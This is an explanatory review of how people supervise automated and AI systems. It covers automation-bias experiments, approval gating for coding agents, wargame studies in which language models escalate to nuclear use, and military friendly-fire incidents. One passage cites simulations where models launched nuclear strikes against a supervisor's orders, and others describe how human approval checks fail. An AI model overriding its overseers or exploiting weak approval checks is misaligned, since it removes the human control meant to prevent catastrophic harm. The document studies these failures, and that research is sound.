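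Time pressure makes checking harder. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people switched answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. In the coding experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time was probably spent on repairs.

Skill also matters, and Bainbridge warned that automation erodes it. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A one-session experiment can't show whether skills fade over the years, but these results suggest how many more faults an organisation would leave unfixed if they did.

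Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though they are meant to help people spot errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that participants who accepted wrong answers from the web agent often said it had followed a reasonable process. People found fewer errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps than with either of the other two summaries tested. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from explanations. The 2026 meta-analysis found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained itself, but this doesn't settle whether explanations help people spot errors. If an AI is usually right, an explanation that simply persuades people to defer to it will also raise their scores.

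Supervisors may also fear blame for blocking a good proposal, because they alone would have caused the delay, whereas they could point to the machine's advice if they approved a bad one. This argument is based on incentives, not experimental findings.

### The cost of approving 1,000 proposals

Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. A careful supervisor who catches 90% of the errors lets 2 through, while a quick one who catches 30% lets 14 through. But careful review takes longer, and a suspicious reviewer may reject more good proposals. Say the careful supervisor spends three minutes on each proposal and wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 good ones, while the quick one spends 20 seconds and wrongly rejects 1%.

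| | No review | Quick review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals that go through | 20 | 14 | 2 |
| Good proposals rejected | 0 | about 10 | 49 |
| Time spent reviewing | 0 | 5.6 hours | 50 hours |
| Share of rejections that are justified | – | 38% | 27% |

The careful supervisor approves 95% of good proposals, but nearly three in four of their objections are mistaken because good proposals outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1. A manager who looked only at the rejections might conclude that the supervisor was being obstructive.

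Whether careful review is worth its cost depends on the harm an error does. Let H be the cost of one wrong proposal that goes through, measured in minutes of staff time, and suppose each wrongful rejection takes ten minutes to sort out. The total costs are then:

- no review: 20 × H
- quick review: 431 + 14 × H
- careful review: 3,490 + 2 × H

Quick review is worthwhile if an error does more harm than losing about 72 minutes of staff time, and careful review becomes the best option above about 255 minutes. A slightly wrong lettuce order might fall below the first figure, so a warehouse could reasonably let it through unchecked. An attack on the wrong vehicle is so much worse that the time saved by quick review is irrelevant. But if all 1,000 proposals arrive in one eight-hour shift, careful review takes seven people, and an organisation that assigns one person to the job will get something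 closer to quick review.

### When a human supervisor makes a bad system acceptable

If supervisors catch few errors, a rule requiring human supervision may do harm by making a system look safer than it is. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), based on a review of 41 policy documents.

Green first argues that people are bad at the oversight these policies require of them. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overruled algorithms that assess defendants' risk, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining people the algorithm recommended for release. Some policies try to prevent rubber-stamping by asking for "meaningful" oversight, but none of those he reviewed says how to recognise it. Article 14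 of the EU's later AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

Green then argues that such rules protect the wrong people, because they reassure the public, which lets an agency buy a system it would otherwise struggle to justify, and leave frontline staff to take the blame when it fails. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks a system that nobody would trust without frequent human corrections should be improved or not used at all.

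His alternative puts the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm for a serious decision, an agency would have to publish a report explaining why the algorithm is suitable and giving evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then help decide whether to approve it.

The argument about blame is strong, and it applies to a general or a factory owner as much as to a police chief. The claim that people can't supervise algorithms is less certain outside Green's field. Courts and welfare agencies deal with predictions about human behaviour, which are hard to check at the time, while a laboratory supervisor can often measure a sample again. Green also cites a counterexample in which child-welfare staff overruled many of an algorithm's errors. He doesn't propose simply removing the human, which in the example above would let through 20 errors instead of 14.

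### Training, design and fewer approvals

Experiments give uneven support to the common argument that organisations can make supervision better. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that training, design and well-chosen procedures can reduce automation bias.

Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who did the flight task alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, telling participants that they must verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no significant difference. Participants who were taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

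Feedback looks more promising. After the first three coding tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent faults that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks suited the task better and they interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Some of the gain may come from practice, and one participant said the feedback had made them suspect a trap in the questions.

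Changes to the display have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their twelve participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Green considers another design promising, in which people make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's suggestion, so they have their own judgement to compare with it.

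Organisations can also change how they divide work between people and AI. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation that controlled experiments still need to test. However, it fits Bainbridge's advice that operators should regularly do some of the work themselves.

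The case for fewer approvals comes mostly from software development, where agents may ask permission hundreds of times in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave users too little information to judge its effect, for example by showing a short command that ran a much longer script. Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar requests and skipped review when short of time.

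*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. In the earlier example, suppose a filter picks out 100 of the 1,000 proposals, and these contain 16 of the 20 errors. A careful supervisor can review the 100 in five hours and catch about 14 errors, so about 6 of the 20 go through. Quickly reviewing all 1,000 takes slightly longer and lets 14 through.

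Safety then depends on the filter, because nobody looks at the four errors it misses, and those could be the worst. There is also little experience with such filters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that screening by risk was the only approach claimed to offer both security and few interruptions, and that no product in use had adopted it.

Asking for approval less often doesn't help if the requests come at the wrong time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later step. If the agent asks after it has done something irreversible, the person can no longer control the outcome.

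### What these experiments can't show about trained operators

Most of the participants were students, members of the public or volunteers using an unfamiliar system, so trained operators could do better. Skilled programmers found more faults than beginners, and in the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited through online piecework sites benefited less from AI than other participants. One participant in the coding experiment said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high.

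Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to behave differently from the public. This is hard to accept because soldiers train for the task and the study's participants could barely do it. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that later research should study people who work in national security.

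In other ways, laboratory experiments may overstate how well people supervise automated systems. The computer in the flight experiment was wrong 12 times in about an hour, and four of the six coding tasks contained a fault. An operator who sees one real error a month has much less reason to stay alert. Short experiments also leave out night shifts, fading skills and pressure from a commander or customer who is waiting for an answer.

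Trained professionals also make errors when supervising automated systems. The Patriot missile crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were trained soldiers. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but it isn't clear that an employer can create that feeling. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had not been there.

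*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on oversight relies heavily on artificial checking tasks, and that studies of how people supervise AI in real workplaces have only just begun. An organisation could test its own supervisors by inserting wrong but harmless proposals into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch. The error rate would need to be realistic, because people who expect frequent tests will be more watchful than usual. Many organisations lack even basic records. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited what their agents did.

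## Language models in simulated military crises

The harm an inattentive supervisor lets through depends on what the machine proposes. Researchers cannot safely test its proposals in a real military crisis, so they use wargames, which armed forces have long used to rehearse decisions. In these games, a language model takes the place of the generals and ministers. Language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to write replies to instructions.

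### How a simulated crisis works

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a game for eight invented nations, each named after a colour and run by its own copy of the same model. Each copy receives its nation's history and goals, the state of the world and a list of 27 permitted actions, which range from trade talks through cyberattacks to a nuclear strike. A game lasts 14 turns, and each turn stands for a day:

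1. Each model writes up to 250 words of private reasoning, chooses up to three actions and can send any number of messages.
2. The program reveals the actions and updates figures such as each nation's military capacity and economic output.
3. Another language model writes a summary of the consequences, which goes into the next day's instructions.

Afterwards the researchers convert the actions into an escalation score. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which reused the game, describes a scale from −2 for a peaceful step, such as opening negotiations, to 60 for a nuclear attack. Thirty peaceful steps would offset one nuclear attack on that scale, so a low average score doesn't rule out a nuclear attack in one of the games.

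Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, that newer ones have long since replaced. All five escalated to some extent, and most did so even when the game began without conflict. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict. The simulated nations tended to arm against each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, and in some of their private reasoning the models argued for deterrence or for striking first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

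### Comparing models with experts

A game played only by models doesn't show whether people would do any better. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to language models and to people. The people were 48 teams of specialists, 214 in all, with backgrounds in the armed forces, government, intelligence or universities. They advised a fictional US president about a confrontation between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. On the first of two moves, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. On the second move, the teams had to plan what to do next.

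GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by writing out the discussions of imaginary teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Some of the differences were towards caution, as all three models were more likely than the experts to favour holding fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon for automated targeting more than the experts did.

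The president had three priorities, in order of importance: to protect American lives, to limit damage to the ships and to avoid escalating the crisis. When the researchers added this list to GPT-3.5's briefing, the model recommended firing on Chinese vessels more often, which a president who asked for restraint would not expect. The model may have given most weight to the first priority.

The imaginary team members also agreed with each other far too easily. Describing them as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. A planner would therefore have learned little from these models about how a particular group of foreign leaders would react.

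The experts' choices did not change significantly with the accuracy of the new weapon or the training of its crew, although both should matter to anyone deciding when to use it.

### Nuclear crises between two models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

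Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, arranged on a ladder that Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The ladder runs from complete surrender (−95) through diplomatic protest and conventional war to a limited nuclear strike (450) and an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres (1,000). The models were shown the description of each option but not its number.

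Each model appeared 14 times, 12 times against the other models and twice in the game against itself, where it played both sides. The table shows the share of those appearances in which the model reached each threshold.

| Threshold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
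| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Nuclear signalling was almost universal, but the models reached all-out war only three times. Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident or a misunderstood order. This caused two of the wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen actions at 725 and 950. Gemini deliberately chose the other, in a scenario where Payne had told the models that the side to strike first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation.

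The figures for tactical use may be somewhat too high. They count every action valued at 450 or more, but the steps at 850 and 950 are threats, which a model could make without having fired anything. Even so, the rates are remarkable compared with the historical record, in which no crisis between great powers has ended in nuclear use. Nuclear moves in the simulations also did not work well as deterrents. Across 268 of them, the opponent stepped down only 25% of the time.

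### Deadlines and concessions

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2's play differed most between the two kinds of game. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against other models, and its highest action typically scored 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and its typical highest action scored 900, between threatening enemy cities and preparing to destroy them. It reached 450 or above in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one.

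In one game the models competed for mineral deposits, and the side with more territory after turn 15 would get them all. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It wrote that a nuclear strike could invite retaliation but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a limited strike and won.

Tests without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 look much more restrained than it was. Payne suspects that training models to give answers people approve of sets a high threshold for escalation but doesn't prohibit it, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. The stakes may also partly explain why the model escalated more under deadlines, because two of the four deadline scenarios also threatened a side with destruction. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the stakes from that of the deadlines. The minerals game suggests that a deadline can matter even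 when survival is not at stake.

No model made a concession in any game, even when it was losing. The eight options for doing so ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. When the models de-escalated, they did so only by using less force.

Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but his rules discouraged concessions. Territory moved towards whichever side had escalated more that turn, and a large enough lead ended the game, so a model that gave ground would have lost sooner. The scenarios also described backing down as ruinous. In a real crisis, a concession can be part of a bargain that both sides prefer to war, but the models had no way to make such a bargain in this game.

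The rules don't explain everything, however. In the scenario about keeping the trust of allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached 850 within 16 turns. Each model appeared only 14 times, so a single game can shift a percentage in the table by seven points. The differences between models are therefore less certain than the general pattern.

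### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of long games. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state has to decide how far to escalate. The other 75 are split equally among arms control, stopping other countries' weapons programmes and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country names and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

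An escalation question offers five choices: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The two nuclear options together made up between 8% of answers for ERNIE and 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of the nuclear answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never chose it.

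The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. The researchers gave each model the same prompt five times, shuffling only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts, and this rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, a model's five answers to a prompt included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices.

The models also answered differently depending on the country's name, choosing a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the difference may be sensible. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage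 points.

A model's restraint in one area didn't carry over to others. Almost every answer rejected building nuclear weapons, yet GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time. The multiple-choice format explains some of these refusals. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

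Less than 2% looks very different from the rates in Payne's games, but a game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model chose nuclear use 2% of the time, independently on each turn, the chance that it would do so at least once in 16 turns is

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%.

Payne's models reached 450 or above in 64% to 86% of their appearances. Repetition can therefore explain part of the gap, and his scenarios and scoring probably explain much of the rest. By the same calculation, a rate that seems acceptable for one answer may be too high for a system that people consult throughout a crisis.

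### The language of the prompt

In most of these games, early choices change the later rounds. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, avoided this by writing the first nine rounds in advance. The model advises a nation called Alpha, which is competing with Beta for a fictional resource. It makes one decision, in the tenth and final round, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch nuclear weapons). Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and it armed them in round nine. A launch destroys Beta before it can retaliate and wins the game immediately. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

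Nine models played in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times in each combination. Alpha began the last round far behind, level or far ahead. When far ahead, it would win without a launch. The table gives some of the launch rates.

| Model and Alpha's position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, far behind | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
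| Claude Sonnet 4.6, far ahead | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, far behind | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, far ahead | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, far ahead | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

The three Claude models and Gemini Pro launched less often in Japanese than in English, but switching from English to another language did not consistently reduce launches. Gemini Pro launched every time in French and Portuguese, and five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

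Touchent then tested whether the language of the prompt or the language of the reasoning caused the difference, using Claude Sonnet with Alpha far ahead. With an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of runs when it had to reason in English and 37% when it had to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%, respectively. The reasoning language evidently mattered more. Translation can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%, since both conditions used the same English prompt. This addresses an objection to the main experiment, that Claude Opus had translated the prompts and might have changed their tone.

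Without any instruction about how to reason, Sonnet launched in 40% of English runs. When told to write all its analysis in English, the language it was already working in, it launched more than twice as often.

Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on victims, and that the models learn this emphasis. When Alpha was far ahead, Sonnet's reasoning contained moral terms in 80% of Japanese runs and 43% of English runs. In English, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs with moral terms and 11 of the 17 without them. The model writes its reasons and its decision together, so these results can't show that the moral language caused the restraint.

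### Instructions that reduce escalation

If small changes to a prompt can make a model more aggressive, other small changes should make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter tested this in Rivera and colleagues' game, using only changes that an official without technical training could make. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran ten games for each change, all starting without a conflict.

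Elbaum and Panter changed the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks its next word. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38%, from 6.37 to 3.96, and lowering it almost to zero cut the score by 48%. They also changed the instructions. Asking the model to think about how to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others reduced the score by 28%, asking it to think about de-escalation reduced it by 57%, and giving it a short summary of research on escalation reduced it by 8%. With the de-escalation request, the model stopped using nuclear weapons, though it had rarely used them before.

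Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results undermine the idea that such models are bound to escalate. But the nations still escalated during the game, though less, and the experiment covered only one model and one starting situation. The score also doesn't measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so a model that never recommended force would score very well but be of little use to a country under attack.

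Each addition was about 50 words in a prompt of roughly 1,800. If so few words can cut escalation by more than half, a careless or hostile user may be able to increase it just as easily.

### From a game to a real decision

The 2026 studies all tested GPT-5.2. It chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions. In Payne's games, it always reached the nuclear threshold when there was a deadline but seldom did otherwise. When Touchent prompted it in English, it launched every time, even when Alpha was already winning. These rates measure different things, and nobody could have predicted Touchent's result from Jensen and colleagues' result.

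The most robust finding across the studies is that a model's rate of escalation depends on the set-up. It changed with a list of priorities in the study by Lamparth and colleagues, a deadline in Payne's, a country's name in the one by Jensen and colleagues, and the language in Touchent's. Not every model reacts to every change, but no study supports treating the rate of escalation as a fixed trait of a model. The evidence that models are more warlike than people is much weaker. Only Lamparth and colleagues gave models and people the same crisis, and their results were mixed.

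Presenting the decision as a game probably makes models more willing to use force. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the strike was a move in a board game. Game framing can't be the whole explanation, though, because models also escalated when Rivera and colleagues told them that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation.

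Using invented countries is another weakness of these wargames, because the models' answers in Jensen and colleagues' study varied so much between real ones. A model used by a government would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, so officials would need to test that whole system. Wargames also have no real consequences, so even a perfect match between the human experts' choices and a model's would not show how either would act with lives at stake.

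The models also had different roles. Payne's models acted as leaders whose decisions took effect immediately, while those tested by Touchent and by Jensen and colleagues gave advice, a role closer to how governments expect to use such models. Elbaum and Panter describe tools under development that help officials plan and compare options, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons. A nuclear threat suggested by a model would then be made only if officials acted on the advice. But Rivera and colleagues warn that officials may come to follow such advice with little thought, and the experiments on automation bias make this plausible.

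Putting a model in command would remove even that check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Instructions alone would not reliably limit such a system.

When a model is used as an adviser, inconsistency is the more immediate problem. An official who asks once gets one answer, often with a confident explanation, and can't tell that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Asking several times takes little effort and would expose some of this inconsistency. But consistent advice is not necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent model on Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

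## What automated weapons have done in use

Armed forces used automated warning and weapon systems for decades before language models existed, and some of those systems have made serious mistakes in service. Official inquiries explain a few of these mistakes in detail. Evidence about the wars of the 2020s comes mostly from journalists, and from armies and manufacturers with reasons to defend what they did.

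### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting American missile launches. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the US National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. An alarm sounded and "LAUNCH" appeared in red on Petrov's screen. Four more warnings followed, and the last read "MISSILE STRIKE". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, retells the story in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*.

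Oko automatically detected launches and interpreted the satellite signals. Petrov received its conclusions and could compare them with reports from ground radar. His orders were to pass any warning up the chain of command, which could approve a nuclear counterstrike. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, he thought it odd that the United States would attack with only five missiles. He also didn't entirely trust the recently installed system, and after several minutes the radars still had not confirmed the launches. He reported a false alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile engines.

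Sharkey concludes that an autonomous system with the same inputs would have decided to fire. That depends on its rules, because a system programmed to wait for radar confirmation would have held back too. Petrov's other reasons, his idea of what a real American attack would look like and his suspicion of new equipment, are harder to write as rules. If Oko had worked without error for twenty years, he would have had one less reason to doubt it.

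His superiors would still have had to approve a counterstrike, so war would not have been certain even if he had passed the warning on. Accounts of his thinking come mainly from interviews he gave years later. The case shows that a person can catch such an error, but a different officer in his place might have followed orders.

### How Patriot came to fire automatically

Patriot is an American air-defence system that combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience working on such systems, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, with a human "in the loop", Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, with a human "on the loop", it fires unless an operator stops it.

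Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and the radar picture is more ambiguous. Early studies found that the automatic mode handled unusual situations badly, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use it.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for operators to manage every step by hand, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army ended the war confident in the system. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but they didn't reduce that confidence.

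Patriot also failed to fire at a Scud missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The US government's audit office traced the failure to the software in the weapons control computer (reprinted in The Register, 2004). The tracking calculation became less accurate the longer the computer ran, and the computer had been running for more than 100 hours. Closer supervision would hardly have helped, because a crew cannot approve an attack on a missile that the computer isn't tracking.

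### The loss of a British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

The error began when Patriot's computer automatically classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer sorts objects by their flight path and other features, including whether they answer a radio challenge known as IFF (identification friend or foe). Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have matched the threat Iraq posed.

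The radio challenge should have corrected the label, but the Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, which the battery had not loaded. The board suspected that poor communications had made the code harder to obtain.

The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they knew little about which aircraft were nearby. They saw a symbol for a missile heading straight at them and got no reply to their challenge.

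The crew had about one minute to decide. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the whole sequence from classification to destruction took three minutes. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms.

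The board listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working without its own link to headquarters. In the official account, people decided to fire, but their approval added little protection because nearly everything they knew about the target came from the system whose assessment they were approving.

### The loss of an American F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had batteries stay in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone set a launcher to "ready". Ten days later this safeguard failed. Hawley gives the following sequence:

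1. Electromagnetic interference made the radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that they should prepare.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or forgot. The first launcher to become ready therefore fired.
4. The interceptor was of a new type that finds its target with its own seeker during the final approach. There was no missile to find, and it homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

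US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also detected the "missile" and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the other units more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

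The two accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. They may describe the same order, since Hawley says that bringing the launchers to ready was in effect an order to attack. In Central Command's version, both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so a shared weakness could mislead both, as in the common-cause failures described earlier, even though the second battery's report looked like independent confirmation.

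The standby rule added a human decision, as intended, but the person who made the decision misunderstood its effect. A switch that means "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in another is a poor safeguard. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders had encouraged. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

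### What the Army knew beforehand

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, called Patriot's performance against missiles a substantial success but found its largely automatic operating procedure poorly suited to the war in Iraq. The procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but crews in Iraq faced nine ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 flights by their own side. The board also criticised the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which had already performed badly in many exercises.

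The Army also had warnings about Patriot itself. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that the system had misclassified what it tracked in a series of tests. Nobody fully fixed the fault or covered it in operators' training. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for twelve years and had become less skilled at keeping track of aircraft. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of skill loss twenty years earlier. Hawley had applied such research to air defence in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

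After the second shootdown, the Air Force initially overcorrected by barring Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of action. No more missiles came, which he attributed to luck.

The Army later added checks to the launch procedure and taught crews to question the computer's classification. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer, that soldiers still left these jobs before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests. He considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

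Crews still shoot at friendly aircraft. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) says the first sign of the error came when the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile's track. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The ship nearly hit a second jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The group was under attack and had just shot down real missiles and drones. The incident should not be counted as a failure of automation without knowing what the ship's computers contributed, since people under attack can also make this mistake unaided.

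### Defences that people cannot operate fast enough

The Patriot units that shot down two friendly aircraft also protected many people. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Other systems have even less time and must detect, evaluate and respond to a threat within seconds. Sharkey lists the Phalanx gun on American warships, Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets and missiles, and Germany's Mantis gun, which shoots down mortar shells. If twenty missiles arrive within two minutes, a crew that needs one minute for each decision will have considered only two of them when the last one lands. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks that attacks on this scale clearly require a high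 level of automation. He also warns that operators who trust the system too little can interfere when they should leave it alone.

Sharkey doesn't count these defences as fully autonomous weapons because they stay in one place, don't target people, and start only when someone switches them on. These limits reduce the risk but don't remove it. A defensive weapon that was supposed to be aiming at a missile killed the Tornado's crew.

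A simple calculation shows why a crew might fire despite some doubt. Suppose an enemy missile would kill 28 people, as at Dhahran, and a mistaken shot would kill the two people in a friendly aircraft. Let p be the probability that the target really is a missile, and assume that a shot always hits. Firing saves lives on average if

28 × p > 2 × (1 − p), which means p > 1/15, or about 7%.

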